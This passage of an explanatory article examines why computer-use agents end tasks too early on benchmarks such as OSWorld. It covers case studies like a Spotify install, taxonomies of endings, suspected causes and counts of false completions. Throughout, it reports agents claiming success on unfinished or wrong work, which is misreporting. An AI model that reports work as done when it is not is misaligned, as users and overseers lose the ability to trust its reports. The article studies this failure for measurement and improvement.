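# Premature task termination in computer-use agents

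## How computer-use agents end a task, and what it means to end it too early

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates software through its graphical interface. It receives screenshots and issues actions such as clicks and keystrokes, so it can use the same programs people do without any special connection to them. People give these agents ordinary tasks such as installing a program, attaching a file to an email, changing a setting or filling in a spreadsheet. The agent usually works alone, and it has to judge for itself when the task is complete.

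Premature termination is an error in that judgement, in which the agent ends the run before taking actions that the task requires and that it could still take. For example, an agent told to install an application may open the software store, search for the application, and report success from the search results page without clicking Install.

Researchers mostly see premature termination in benchmark results, where it is easy to confuse with other failures. An agent may stop partway, complete the wrong work, or run out of the steps the test allows, and a success rate counts all three simply as failures.

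### The loop

Huang, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?*, describe the agent's work as a series of separate decisions ("GUI" stands for graphical user interface). At step t the agent chooses its next action by the rule

a_t = π(q, I_t, H_t)

Here q is the user's instruction, I_t is the current screenshot and H_t is the history of the run. The agent, π, is a model that turns these three inputs into one action, a_t. The program that runs the test carries out the action, the screen changes, and the agent receives a new screenshot and a longer history for the next step.

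The agent can only infer the state of the computer, such as whether a file is on the disk or an installer has finished, from the screen and what the history retains. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test of agents on desktop software, therefore models each task as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a series of decisions made with only partial information. The history can also be short. In the paper's main experiments, the model received only the three most recent observations and actions, so by step 10 most of the run was no longer in its input.

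One of the agent's available actions ends the run. The agent chooses it the same way it chooses a click or a scroll, and in the basic loop nothing checks the choice. After a mistaken click, the agent can notice and repair the damage at the next step, but it can't correct a mistaken decision to stop because the run is over.

### Who decides that a run is over

The agent, the step budget or an error can end a run.

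A computer-use agent ends a task with a termination action, which takes different forms in different tests. In OSWorld, the agent writes short pieces of Python code that move the mouse or press keys, but it can also output one of three special words. WAIT lets time pass, DONE means that the agent judges the task finished, and FAIL means that the agent judges it infeasible. DONE and FAIL both end the run. Huang and colleagues use a single action called terminate, which carries a status such as "failure". The evaluation company HUD uses a looser form in its own version of the OSWorld tasks, available on Hugging Face. Under its prompt, the agent can end the run by replying "task is infeasible", or simply "failed", in plain text, with no further command to the computer.

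An agent ends a task with DONE to report success or FAIL to report failure. If a log records only that the agent stopped, anyone who later tries to count failures can't tell which it reported.

The step budget is the largest number of actions the test allows in one run. Xie and colleagues set it at 15, which they considered enough for most tasks. HUD prompts the agent to try its best within 200 steps before declaring a task infeasible. In XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scores from 9.1% to 23.0% depending on the budget. A tight budget makes an agent fail tasks it would have completed with more steps, and these failures are not cases of the agent stopping too soon.

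The remaining runs end because of errors. Xie and colleagues mention slow responses that make a task time out, and a crash of the test program also ends the run. These runs provide no evidence about how the agent judges completion, because it never gave a judgement.

### OSWorld and OSWorld-Verified

OSWorld contains 369 tasks on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, using programs such as the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office suite, the Thunderbird mail program, the VS Code text editor and the GIMP image editor. Of these tasks, 268 need a single program and 101 need several. Each run takes place in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the test program can reset to the same starting point.

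After the run, a program called a final-state evaluator inspects the computer to determine whether the task succeeded. Xie and colleagues wrote 134 different evaluation functions. For the task of making VLC the default video player, the evaluator reads the system's default player and looks for VLC's name, without checking how the agent changed the setting. The agent receives a score of 1 for success, a fraction for partial success on some tasks, and 0 otherwise. Thirty of the tasks are infeasible by design, usually because they come from a user's request for a feature that no longer exists or never did. On these tasks, the agent scores 1 by outputting FAIL.

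OSWorld has needed maintenance because websites changed their layout or began to block automated visitors, some instructions turned out to be ambiguous, and some evaluators rejected correct solutions. In July 2025 XLANG Lab, the group behind the benchmark, released an upgraded version, OSWorld-Verified, after working through more than 300 reported problems. Where a task had a real fault, the group mostly repaired the evaluator and left the task unchanged. These repairs matter for measuring premature termination because an agent that stops when a website blocks it has left nothing undone that it could still do. On the official project page, *OSWorld*, XLANG Lab also lets researchers leave out eight tasks that depend on Google Drive. Some results therefore cover 361 tasks, the number that Epoch AI, a research group, gives in its review of the benchmark.

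In 2024, the best agent that Xie and colleagues tested completed 12.24% of the tasks, while computer science students who did not know the software completed 72.36%. By August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% on OSWorld-Verified with a limit of 100 steps, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official results. The cases below come from a much weaker model with a limit of 15 steps.

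That model is UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small agent model from ByteDance. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *InfiniteWeb*, trained it further on websites they had generated automatically, and its success rate on OSWorld-Verified rose from 24.5% to 31.4%. The baseline in such a comparison is the model before the training or added component under study. It may already be trained, as UI-TARS was already specialized for computer use.

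### Four steps towards installing Spotify

Zhang and colleagues compared the two models' runs step by step to see what the extra training had changed. One of their cases is a good example of premature termination because almost nothing else went wrong in it.

The user asks for help installing Spotify, the music player. The project's README file contains the task's wording and evaluator, and Ecosyste.ms' *OSWorld*, an entry in an index of open-source software, reproduces the file as it stood in 2024. After the run, the test program enters `which spotify`, a Linux command that prints the program's location if the system can find it. The evaluator checks that the output contains "spotify" and does not contain "not found". Finding Spotify in a search without installing it would not change that output.

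The baseline and the trained model took the same first three steps, opening Ubuntu Software Center, the system's app store, and searching for "Spotify". At step 4 the baseline called done with the search results on the screen. It had not opened the Spotify entry or clicked Install.

The trained model clicked the Spotify entry in step 4 and Install in step 5. Ubuntu then asked for a password, which the model entered and confirmed in steps 6 and 7. The model spent steps 8 to 13 waiting for the installation and configuring permissions, and it verified that the installation was complete before it stopped.

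The baseline's run meets each part of the definition of premature termination. The agent ended the run itself while required actions remained that it could still have taken. Install was two clicks away, and neither the software store nor the step budget prevented the agent from continuing. It had twelve steps available from step 4 onwards, two more than the trained model needed from that point.

The run also contained no inaccurate clicks, unlike the typical failed run two years earlier. Xie and colleagues sampled 550 failed runs in 2024 and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them. The baseline here found the right program, typed the right word and got the right results. Stopping later still might not have been enough to get Spotify installed, because the baseline never reached the password prompt and nobody knows how it would have handled it.

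### Arabic in VS Code, and an attachment in Thunderbird

Two other cases in *InfiniteWeb* are superficially similar. In one, the task was to change the display language of VS Code to Arabic. Both models opened the command palette, a search box for the editor's commands, and found the display-language command. The baseline then pressed Page Down to move through the list of languages, concluded that Arabic was "not in the visible range", and ended the run after 5 steps. The trained model typed "Arabic" into the search field, scrolled, cleared the field and tried again. It found and selected the language after 15 steps.

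The baseline also stopped early with budget to spare in VS Code, but there it gave up when it met an obstacle, whereas in the Spotify run it treated an unfinished task as finished. Zhang and colleagues list the last step as giving up for VS Code and as done for Spotify. Giving up is sometimes correct. HUD's collection includes a task to switch Chrome's interface to Korean on the same operating system, and the task's evaluator marks it as infeasible. An agent cannot tell from the wording which of the two requests is feasible, so it has to explore, and the baseline did very little of that, pressing Page Down only once.

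The trained model used all 15 of its allowed steps to succeed, so with a limit of 14 the same run would have counted as a failure by exhaustion. A model that persists instead of giving up takes more steps, so a test with a tight step limit will show only part of the improvement.

The Thunderbird case shows the opposite error, continuing after the task is done. The task was to attach a file to an email, and the baseline had attached it after 4 steps. It then repeatedly reopened and cancelled the file selection window for the remaining 11 steps, until it ran out of steps. The trained model finished in 5 steps.

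Zhang and colleagues present this as confusion about whether the task was complete, but their step-by-step comparison makes it doubtful that this was overdue termination, where an agent carries on after the task is already complete. The trained model's fifth step was to save the message to the drafts folder, which the baseline never did. The baseline also failed this task in every repeated run, although in the run they describe the file was in place each time the loop began. Either the evaluator required the saved draft, or the loop left the mail program in a state that the evaluator rejected. If the draft was required, the baseline had one action left and went eleven steps without taking it. In either case, the budget ended the run and the agent never claimed success.

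The way Zhang and colleagues chose these cases limits their use as evidence. To exclude differences due to chance, they kept only tasks on which the baseline failed in every repeated run and the trained model succeeded in every one. This makes the contrasts clear, but it excludes every task on which the baseline stopped early in only some runs, and every task on which the trained model still stops early. The three cases therefore show what these failures look like, but not how common they are. Across all VS Code tasks, the success rate rose from 63.0% to 65.2%, a gain that one striking case could easily make seem larger.

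### Kinds of ending

The three runs, together with some that Xie and colleagues describe, are enough to separate six kinds of ending.

| Ending | What ends the run | State of the work | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping partway | The agent, signalling success | Several required actions are missing | Spotify: done at the search results |
| Omitting only the commit action | The agent, signalling success | Everything is ready, but the change has not taken effect | A completed form and no click on Save |
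| Giving up | The agent, usually signalling failure | An obstacle remains and the agent has stopped trying | VS Code: Arabic "not in the visible range" |
| Finishing the wrong work | The agent, signalling success | The work is complete but differs from the request | The right edit in the wrong spreadsheet column |
| Exhausting the budget | The step limit | The task is incomplete when the steps run out | Thunderbird: eleven steps of opening and cancelling |
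| Failing to stop | The step limit, or the agent after a delay | The task was complete earlier | Thunderbird, if the attachment was all the task required |

An agent terminates prematurely when it stops partway through a task, omits only the commit action, or gives up on a feasible task. A commit action is the step that makes a prepared change take effect, such as clicking Install, Save or Send. Xie and colleagues saw Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus miss one in VS Code, where it typed the new text into the replacement box but did not click the button that replaces every instance of the old text. The Spotify run also lacked its commit action, but it counts as stopping partway because the baseline had not opened the program's entry and would still have had to enter a password and wait after the commit action.

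Finishing the wrong work is a separate failure that more steps would not fix. The same Claude model sometimes mistook column B of a spreadsheet for column C. An agent that makes this mistake, fills in the column and stops has carried out every action in its plan, but its final report is false, like the baseline's report on Spotify. Both are false completions, which are failed runs that end with the agent signalling success. False completions therefore include some runs that did not end early, and they exclude runs in which the agent stops early but says it has given up.

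Running out of steps is also different, because the agent has not decided to stop. Xie and colleagues describe an agent that had to reduce the brightness of an image in GIMP. It did not know which menu to use, so it tried one after another until it reached the step limit. A higher limit might have let that run succeed, but it could not have helped the Spotify run, which ended with eleven steps unused.

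The evaluator's verdict does not show which of these happened. The Spotify, VS Code and Thunderbird baselines all failed. Only the trajectory, the full record of screenshots, reasoning and actions, shows that one declared success, one gave up and one got stuck in a loop. An agent that fails to stop may even receive full marks if its extra actions don't damage the finished work.

Tests sometimes complete a step the agent left undone. In one spreadsheet task in HUD's collection, the test program brings the LibreOffice window to the front after the run and presses Ctrl+S before the evaluator opens the file. An agent that does everything except save the file therefore passes, though in real use its user could lose the changes.

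## Why agents stop partway

A failed run shows where an agent stopped but rarely why. Most proposed causes come from researchers who read failed runs and described what seemed to go wrong. Their explanations are often plausible, but reading a run can't establish that the agent would have continued without the supposed cause. A few experiments change one condition, such as the number of steps or the length of the training examples, and compare the results.

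### Explanations from an early web benchmark

Pan, Kong and colleagues (2024) gave an early account of the problem in *WebCanvas*. They ran language-model agents on live websites and noticed that the agents sometimes judged a task finished after doing only part of it. These agents mostly read a text listing of the page's controls instead of a screenshot, but they worked in the same kind of loop, writing a short thought before each action. Pan and colleagues suggested three reasons for the early stops.

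One reason agents stop partway is that they replace the task with an easier one. In one example, a user asked an agent to track a customer's rebate at Menards, an American hardware chain, using the customer's name, house number and zip code. The agent reached the "Track Your Rebate" page, left the form empty and marked the task as finished. It wrote that "the user has been guided to the correct section for submission". The user wanted the status of the rebate, but the agent treated the task as finding the form.

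An agent may also mistake something it planned to do for something it has done. Suppose it writes that it will enter the zip code, then issues a faulty command that has no effect. The plan remains in its history, and a few steps later the agent reads it and assumes that the zip code has been entered.

Pan and colleagues give no trace of this, but *CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026), a study of small agents that run on local hardware, describes a run that may be an example. OpenCUA-7B, an open computer-use model, had to share a LibreOffice document by email. By step 10 it had attached the document to a message, and it reported success while the message window was still open with the Send button in view. Its earlier clicks on Send had probably missed. The evidence is the model's own remark, made when the researchers' software rejected the stop and had it choose another action.

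The third suggestion is that an agent lowers its standard for completion when it has trouble going further. The Menards run may also be an example of this, since the agent's final thought mentions "overcoming challenges related to the website's interaction model". The trace doesn't show whether the website's difficulty caused the stop, in which case a simpler form would have helped, or whether the agent misread the task and would have stopped at a simple form as well.

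This is weak evidence because Pan and colleagues don't count how many early stops each cause explains, and the thought a model writes beside an action may be a justification for a choice the model would have made anyway.

If agents often misread their old thoughts, removing the record of earlier steps should help them. In the same study, removing it raised GPT-3.5's success rate from 16.5% to 19.2%, lowered GPT-4's from 23.1% to 20.9%, and left that of Mixtral-8x22B, an open model, at 17.3%. Each change amounts to two or three tasks out of 104. The record also holds information that an agent needs, so the comparison can't isolate the harm done by misread thoughts.

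The other result concerns whether agents stop early because they forget parts of the goal. Pan and colleagues added a second model that judged progress and decided when the task was complete. In one version, this judge also received a written account of everything the task required, which the researchers derived from human annotations. With GPT-4 as both agent and judge, the account raised the share of required intermediate states that the agent reached from 42.1% to 52.3%, but the share of tasks it completed fell from 13.8% to 12.3%, or about two fewer tasks out of 130. Because the agent got further without finishing more often, forgetting the goal is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

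### The missed commit action

*Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), a study of blind people's everyday computer use, reports some agent runs that ended one click short of success. Eight screen-reader users spent three weeks giving commands to an agent on their own Windows computers. They issued 1,258 commands across 12 desktop applications, most often Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote. GPT-5 carried out the commands during the study. The researchers later reran them with Claude Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, UI-TARS and Qwen3-VL, starting each run in a fresh copy of the application.

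Four annotators first performed every task to establish the shortest sequence of necessary steps. They then labelled each run as a success, a partial completion (some but not all of the necessary steps done) or a failure, and marked every kind of error that applied. GPT-5 succeeded on 52.5% of the commands and partially completed another 431, on which it completed an average of 68.3% of the necessary steps.

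The annotators found termination failures in 76 of those 431 partial completions (17.6%). Across all five models, the figure was 410 of 2,148 (19.1%). Besides early stopping, this category includes runs in which the agent continued without making substantive changes, or repeated an action when it should have noticed that it was making no progress. In one such run, the agent created a new Excel sheet as requested, failed to signal that it was done, and kept creating more sheets.

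The category may also leave out some early stops. Agents asked to change the font to Arial and the size to 14 sometimes changed only the font. Kodandaram and colleagues call this losing a constraint, and found it in 89 of GPT-5's partial completions and 481 across all models. An agent that signals completion at that point has terminated prematurely, because it could still have changed the size. The paper does not report how many of these runs ended that way. One run can carry several labels, so adding the categories together would not give the total number of early stops either.

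The font example resembles the shrunken goal in *WebCanvas*. The missed commit action looks different because the agent kept the goal. Told to "Save this file as a PDF" in Word, it found the export option and selected PDF, but never clicked the final Save button. The button was probably in the agent's input, since the models in this study received a structured list of the controls on the screen as well as a screenshot. Kodandaram and colleagues conclude that the agent failed to recognize when a choice takes effect.

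The point at which a change takes effect differs between parts of the same program. Choosing a font in Word changes the selected text at once, while choosing a file type in an export window changes nothing until the user confirms. An agent that treats the two alike will stop too soon in the export window. This is a reasonable guess about why capable models make this error in ordinary use, as the study found they do. But the study did not test it, for instance by comparing similar tasks with and without a confirmation button, and did not report how often agents missed the commit action.

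The commands came from real users, which makes the study more realistic than most benchmarks, but the percentages cover only what those users chose to attempt. Some avoided banking, passwords and personal documents, and some gave up on kinds of tasks that had repeatedly failed.

### Screens that lag and state that stays hidden

An agent can reason correctly about a screenshot and still be wrong about the computer's state, because the screenshot may be out of date or leave out relevant information.

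Tests of agents tend to hide timing problems because researchers usually evaluate an agent as if the interface waits for it to think (*One Step, Four Clocks*, 2026). In real use the screen keeps changing, and an action that was correct when the agent chose it may be wrong by the time it reaches the program. An agent can also click too early. In *SHIELDA*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) list 36 kinds of agent failure drawn from 55 earlier studies, including actions on controls that have not finished loading, which the program may ignore. "Stopping Too Early" is a separate entry, but the two can be connected. If a program ignores a click on Save, the agent's history still contains the click, and the agent may later count the file as saved.

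Lag can also hide a remaining step. Suppose an agent clicks Save and receives its next screenshot just before a window appears asking whether to replace an existing file. The screenshot shows the finished document and no sign of a problem. If the agent ends the run there, the file won't be saved.

Unfinished screens can be hard to recognize. *WaitLens* (2026) describes a software testing tool that uses a vision model to judge when a page is ready. In one evaluation, the tool accepted a page too early in 15.64% of interactions. In a case from Meituan, a Chinese shopping and delivery platform, a merchant's name and header were visible, but the list of packages and the purchase buttons had not yet appeared. The page showed no loading symbol, so the gap looked intentional. The model in *WaitLens* was not given the preceding action or the purpose of the test. A computer-use agent has both, so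 it might make fewer such errors. Judging whether a page has loaded also differs from judging whether a task is complete, and none of these works measures how often lag leads an agent to stop.

Hidden state is a problem even when the screenshot is current. A document looks the same before and after saving, apart from a small mark that some editors show for unsaved changes. *EchoPath* (2026), a memory system for agents, instructs the model that checks for completion to reject an edit if the editor shows such a mark. *StateAct* (2026) gives an example from spreadsheets, where a cell displays the same total whether it contains a formula or a typed number. Other relevant rows may be hidden or off screen.

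Hidden state can make a finished task look unfinished, as well as the reverse. *Interactive Reward Agent* (2026) includes a task in which an agent had to read a price from a picture of a receipt and record it in a new document on the desktop. A judge that could open files and inspect the computer gave the run full marks. A judge that saw only the first and last screenshots gave it 0.55 out of 1, treating the task as partly done. Hidden state therefore explains why agents judge completion unreliably, but not why they would lean towards stopping.

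A single screenshot is also a poor guide to how far a run has progressed. *Training High-Level Schedulers with Execution-Feedback Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon GUI Automation* (2025) reports a test in which three agents saw two screenshots from the same run and had to decide which came first. They did well when the screenshots were one step apart but much worse as the gap grew. One reason is that long tasks return to the same screens, such as a phone's home screen, so an early screenshot can be identical to a late one. The test did not examine whether these agents stopped early.

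Sometimes the fault is in the software around the model. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) describes "fake-success" cases, in which the software accepts a task as complete without any evidence from the computer's state. It also describes a desktop agent, Clevrr-Computer, whose software always reports the display size to the model as 1920 by 1080 pixels, whatever the real size. On a different display, even a better model would be working from false information, and its clicks could miss their targets while its history records them as made.

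### More steps and a longer history

If agents stop early because they have too few steps or keep too little of the run's history, giving them more of either is an easy fix. Lee and Choi tested both possibilities on OSWorld with two models small enough to run locally, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and OpenCUA-7B. In one set of runs, they set the step budget at 15, 50 or 100 while the agent kept its four most recent screenshots and responses. In another, they held the budget at 50 and let the agent keep none, one or four of its most recent screenshots and responses. They sorted the runs into successes, repetitive loops, false claims of success, runs that used up the budget without looping, and other failures.

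Loops and false claims of success made up most of the failures in nearly every setting. Qwen3-VL looped more often than OpenCUA, which more often claimed success too soon. Running out of steps without looping was a substantial problem only with a 15-step budget. A larger budget or a longer history prevented some of those cases, but the agents mostly went on to claim success falsely instead, and the success rate rose little.

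In Lee and Choi's repeated runs, doubling the step budget from 50 to 100 changed Qwen3-VL's average success rate from 35.31% to 35.42%, and OpenCUA's from 27.21% to 26.06%. With 100 steps, OpenCUA reached the limit on about 19 of the 361 tasks and falsely claimed success on about 241.

OpenCUA made most of its false claims with steps to spare, so a shortage of steps can't be the main reason for them. Restoring a few recent screenshots is also not enough to cure the problem in these two models. These results don't show that extra steps cause early stopping, because a run that the test cuts off at step 15 can't end with a false claim at step 20. Some of the shift would therefore occur even if the agent's judgement stayed the same.

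The experiment leaves other explanations open. Four screenshots cover a small part of a 50-step run, and a longer or better organized record might help more. Larger models might also make better use of the history. Lee and Choi call the false claims "premature", but their categories don't separate agents that stop early from agents that finish the wrong work. The 241 tasks almost certainly include both kinds of failure.

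They also measured how consistently models decided to stop. When a model proposed ending a run, they sampled four more actions from it with the same inputs. All the samples agreed on stopping in 78.2% of cases for Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and 88.2% for a smaller Qwen3-VL model, but in only 40.8% for OpenCUA. In the email run described earlier, one of the four extra samples also ended the task, and the other three clicked Send.

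OpenCUA could therefore produce the missing action from the same screen and history that had led it to stop, so in that run, at least, it did not stop because it lacked a next step. Some of the disagreement between samples comes from the sampling method, because OpenCUA normally takes its most probable action and the extra samples allowed more randomness. Samples can also disagree when the task is complete. Still, the figures suggest that many of OpenCUA's decisions to stop were close, while the Qwen models' decisions were more consistent, whether right or wrong.

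### Training data and rewards

Agents learn when to stop from their training. Many first learn by imitating a stronger model's actions on example tasks. If those examples are short or end carelessly, the agent may learn to stop too soon.

The closest experiment concerns agents that type commands into a text terminal instead of using a graphical interface. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained four versions of the same model, Qwen3-8B, on the same set of about 59,400 completed runs by a teacher. For each version, they cut the runs off at a different length, roughly 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). They then gave each version eight attempts at every task in Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work.

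Successful attempts rose from 78 with the shortest examples to 97 and then 111 as the examples got longer, then levelled off at 110 with the longest. Dang and colleagues conclude that short examples cause premature termination, while the longest ones make agents persist too much. The experiment isolates the effect of example length on success, but they did not count early stops, so the claim about premature termination goes further than their measurements.

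One measure of persistence is the number of recoveries, meaning successful attempts in which the agent met an error and overcame it. Recoveries increased from 61 with the shortest examples to 83 with the longest. But other successes increased too, and the share of successes that were recoveries went from 78% to 75%. By this measure, the agents got better at the tasks in general, with no particular gain in persistence. A separate manual analysis of 36 tasks did find a small rise in the share of recoveries, from 39% to 44%.

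Results on individual tasks also support the claim. One task required the agent to repair a failing build of an old Fortran program, so it could succeed only by continuing after an error. The version trained on the shortest examples succeeded in 2 of 8 attempts, and the version trained on the longest succeeded in 7. In another task, collecting data from a website, the version trained on the shortest examples never recovered after seeing the relevant bug. Sometimes it accepted the faulty result, much like the agent that Pan and colleagues describe as lowering its standard. At other times it edited the wrong file or spent its remaining steps on an unrelated error, neither of which is early stopping. Even the version trained on the longest examples sometimes checked its work only roughly and stopped with errors remaining.

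The cut-off could plausibly encourage early stops. When training omits everything after the first 4,000 tokens, it omits the ending of every longer run, so the training data includes only the endings of short runs. The model might learn from them that tasks finish quickly, or it might learn too little about recovering from errors. Dang and colleagues' results can't distinguish between these possibilities, and nobody has shown that the effect carries over to agents that work from screenshots.

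The teacher may also be a poor judge of when to stop. *AgentCPM-Report* (2026), which describes an agent that researches and writes long reports, observed that teacher models often either kept expanding a report indefinitely or stopped at an arbitrary point. To avoid copying these endings, the paper made the teacher continue past its own stopping point, picked a suitable draft from the resulting series, and relabelled the action at that point as the end. This choice shows that practitioners take bad endings in training data seriously, but it does not measure how much such endings harm computer-use agents.

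Rewards could have a similar effect. In reinforcement learning, an agent is scored on the tasks it tries, so it has no reason to take steps that don't affect the score. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) includes the instructions for a model that judges whether runs succeeded. Under these instructions, a missing save does not count as a failure unless the task explicitly asks for one. The rule is sensible for many tasks, but an agent trained on such scores could learn that saving is optional. This is conjecture, since no experiment compares agents trained with and without the rule.

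Two other explanations are also conjecture. Some training schemes could penalize long runs to save time and money, and an agent could reduce the penalty by stopping sooner. The training data could also contain too many final steps. Termination makes up one action in five if the examples average five actions, but only one in twenty if they average twenty. A model trained on the shorter examples might learn to treat stopping as a likely choice on any screen. To test either idea, researchers would have to train otherwise identical agents with different penalties or different shares of final steps, then count early stops separately from other failures. None of the experiments above does this.

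### Which causes fit the Spotify run

Zhang and colleagues asked their baseline model to install Spotify, and it stopped at the search results. They did not test why, but the trace makes some explanations more likely than others.

The run was only four steps long, so the agent did not run out of steps and probably did not lack history. Unlike in the VS Code run, the agent met no apparent obstacle that might have led it to lower its standard. Screen lag is also an unlikely cause, because the search results had already appeared and the agent had not started an installation that could still be running in the background.

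Failing to recognize the commit action can't explain every early stop either. It could explain the PDF example, where the agent had reached the last window, but the Spotify agent stopped before it got to the Install button.

The Spotify run most closely resembles the Menards run. In both, the agent reached a screen from which it could have continued to what the user wanted, but treated reaching that screen as the task. The best available description of the Spotify run is therefore that the agent pursued a smaller goal than the user's. The published comparison summarizes the baseline's last step as "Done: Search results displayed", which fits this description, but it does not include the model's reasoning at that step. The actions in the trace would look the same if the model had written earlier that it would install Spotify and then wrongly assumed it had done so.

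The model may have narrowed the goal because of its training. Zhang and colleagues changed this behaviour by training the model further on generated websites, but they introduced the new websites, new tasks and a reward for partial progress together. It is therefore unclear which of these led to the improvement, or what in the model's earlier training had been at fault.

The baseline failed the Spotify task in every repeated run, so chance is a less likely explanation here than for many of OpenCUA's stops. However, some of those Spotify failures may not have occurred at the search results. Sampling the fourth step again from the same screen and history would show how often the agent makes the same decision. Repeating the run with instructions that explicitly mention clicking Install and the password prompt would show whether the agent had lost track of part of the goal.

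## Counting runs that end with a false claim of completion

A benchmark produces hundreds of runs, and reading each one step by step takes time, so most researchers rely on what the test program already records: how each run ended and whether the evaluator accepted the result. A short script can then find the false completions, which are the runs where the agent reported success but the evaluator rejected the result. Published percentages for them range from 10% to 100%, partly because researchers divide the same kind of count by different totals.

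### Premature and overdue endings on phones

Chen, Yuen and colleagues (2024) gave an early set of definitions in *SPA-BENCH*. They ran 11 smartphone agents on 340 tasks in English and Chinese apps and recorded whether the agent, the step limit or an error ended each run. They call a run a self-reported completion if the agent stopped because it judged the task finished.

Chen and colleagues then compared how each run ended with whether it succeeded. Their premature termination rate is the share of self-reported completions that failed. Their overdue termination rate is the share of runs reaching the step limit in which the agent had completed the task without recognizing it. They use "premature" broadly, so an agent that sets an alarm for the wrong time and stops counts the same as one that stops before setting any alarm.

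Together the two rates nearly determine an agent's success rate. Leaving aside runs that ended in errors,

success rate = s(1 − p) + m·o

where s is the share of runs that ended in self-reported completion, p is the premature termination rate, m is the share that reached the step limit and o is the overdue termination rate. On the 150 English tasks that needed one app, an agent called M3A ended 84.7% of its runs itself and was wrong in 24.4% of those. None of its runs at the limit had succeeded, so its success rate was 0.847 × 0.756, or 64.0%. Another agent, SeeAct, was wrong in only 10.0% of its self-reported completions, but it reported completion in just 30 runs. It reached the limit in 116 runs, and 32 of those had succeeded. More than half of its 59 successes were therefore runs that it had not managed to end.

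Chen and colleagues noticed that agents with a lower premature rate tended to have a higher overdue rate. They suggest that each agent has an internal threshold for deciding that a task is complete. An agent with a strict threshold makes fewer false claims but more often continues after the work is done.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak and comes mostly from SeeAct, which had the lowest premature rate and the highest overdue rate. MobileAgent was low on both measures (10.9% and 9.5%), and AppAgent was fairly high on both (34.7% and 19.7%). Across the seven agents that used OpenAI's GPT-4o on these tasks, the rank correlation between the two rates is only about −0.2, and it turns slightly positive without SeeAct. Three agents built on fine-tuned models had premature rates of 97% or more and overdue rates of about 2%, which fits the explanation. But they solved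 no more than 2% of the tasks, so nearly any claim of completion they made was bound to be false. A proper test would vary the threshold within one agent, because different agents also differ in how good they are at the tasks.

### One count, three percentages

Han, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop, Recover, and Search*, count false completions on the desktop. Their agent, VLAA-GUI, attempted the reduced set of 361 OSWorld-Verified tasks. It normally includes a completion check that can refuse a claim of success, but they also ran it with the check removed, and those runs are the relevant ones here. They report three measures:

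- False DONE/Failed is the number of false completions divided by the number of failed runs.
- False DONE/All is the same number divided by all 361 tasks.
- DONE accuracy is the share of all "done" signals that were correct.

For an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a limit of 100 steps, the paper's appendix reports 105 false completions, or 95.5% of failures, which implies 110 failed runs. The appendix also reports a DONE accuracy of 69.6%. The 105 false completions are therefore the other 30.4% of "done" signals, so the agent must have signalled "done" about 345 times. The same arithmetic works for Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which produced 102 false completions.

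| False completions as a share of | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs (False DONE/Failed) | 105 of 110, or 95.5% | 102 of 111, or 91.9% |
| All tasks (False DONE/All) | 105 of 361, or 29.1% | 102 of 361, or 28.3% |
| All "done" signals (100% minus DONE accuracy) | 105 of about 345, or 30.4% | 102 of about 338, or 30.2% |

The 95.5% is the share of Sonnet's failed runs in which it claimed success. About seven in ten of all its success claims were still true. For deciding whether to trust a report of success, the relevant figure is in the last row, which is the same measure as Chen and colleagues' premature termination rate.

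The last two rows are close together only because VLAA-GUI ended almost every run with "done". By contrast, SeeAct's 3 false completions were 10% of its completion claims but 2% of its tasks.

False DONE/Failed also depends heavily on the step budget. When Han and colleagues cut the limit from 100 steps to 15, Gemini's false completions fell from 102 to 63, while its failed runs rose from 111 to about 163. The share of its failures that ended in a false claim therefore dropped from 91.9% to 38.7%. Sonnet's share dropped from 95.5% to 53.7%. Gemini's DONE accuracy rose only from 69.8% to 75.5%, so it had not become much better at judging completion. Most of its additional failures were probably runs that the limit cut off before it could claim anything.

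The count also depends on how failure is defined, because some OSWorld tasks give partial credit. If 110 of Sonnet's runs failed, 251 did not, but its average score in this setting was 68.81%, equivalent to about 248 fully solved tasks. Han and colleagues therefore appear to exclude at least some runs with partial credit from the failures. An agent that stops partway may well earn partial credit, so the count of 105 could leave out some early stops.

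### A second count on the same tasks

In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) independently counted false claims of completion on the same 361 tasks, again with a limit of 100 steps. Their agent has three parts, all using Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus. A gate first inspects the computer and refuses tasks that look infeasible. A planner then writes a list of milestones, and an executor operates the screen until it calls either "done" or "fail".

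The runs were labelled automatically. A run counted as failed if its OSWorld score was below 0.99, even if it earned partial credit. The executor's final call showed whether it had claimed completion. Of the 71 failed runs, 64 ended with a claim of completion, six ran out of steps, and one was stopped by a content filter at the model's provider. None ended with the agent declaring failure. The 64 false completions were 90% of failures, 17.7% of all tasks and 19.3% of the agent's 331 claims of completion.

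The instructions may partly explain why the executor never declared failure. Its prompt reserves "fail" for unrecoverable errors and tells it not to question the gate's decision that a task is feasible. The gate wrongly passed seven infeasible tasks, and all seven ended in a false claim of completion, even though the executor had correctly written in its reasoning that four of them were infeasible. But the prompt can't fully explain the result, because the executor could have called "fail" and never did in about 9,100 model calls.

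Many of these runs looked different from the four-step Spotify run. Claims made within ten steps were correct 88% of the time, but those made after more than fifty steps were correct only 41% of the time. In one failed browser task, the executor wrote, "Wait, I've been going in circles", and later called "done". Kumar and colleagues built an alarm that uses signs like this, along with the amount of text the model produces and the way the screen changes. It caught 42.3% of failures, a median of 31 steps before the end, and went off in 6.6% of successful runs.

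They also ran UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the small baseline model from the Spotify case, on the same tasks. It solved 113 of them and claimed completion 214 times, and 118 of those claims were false. The two agents compare as follows.

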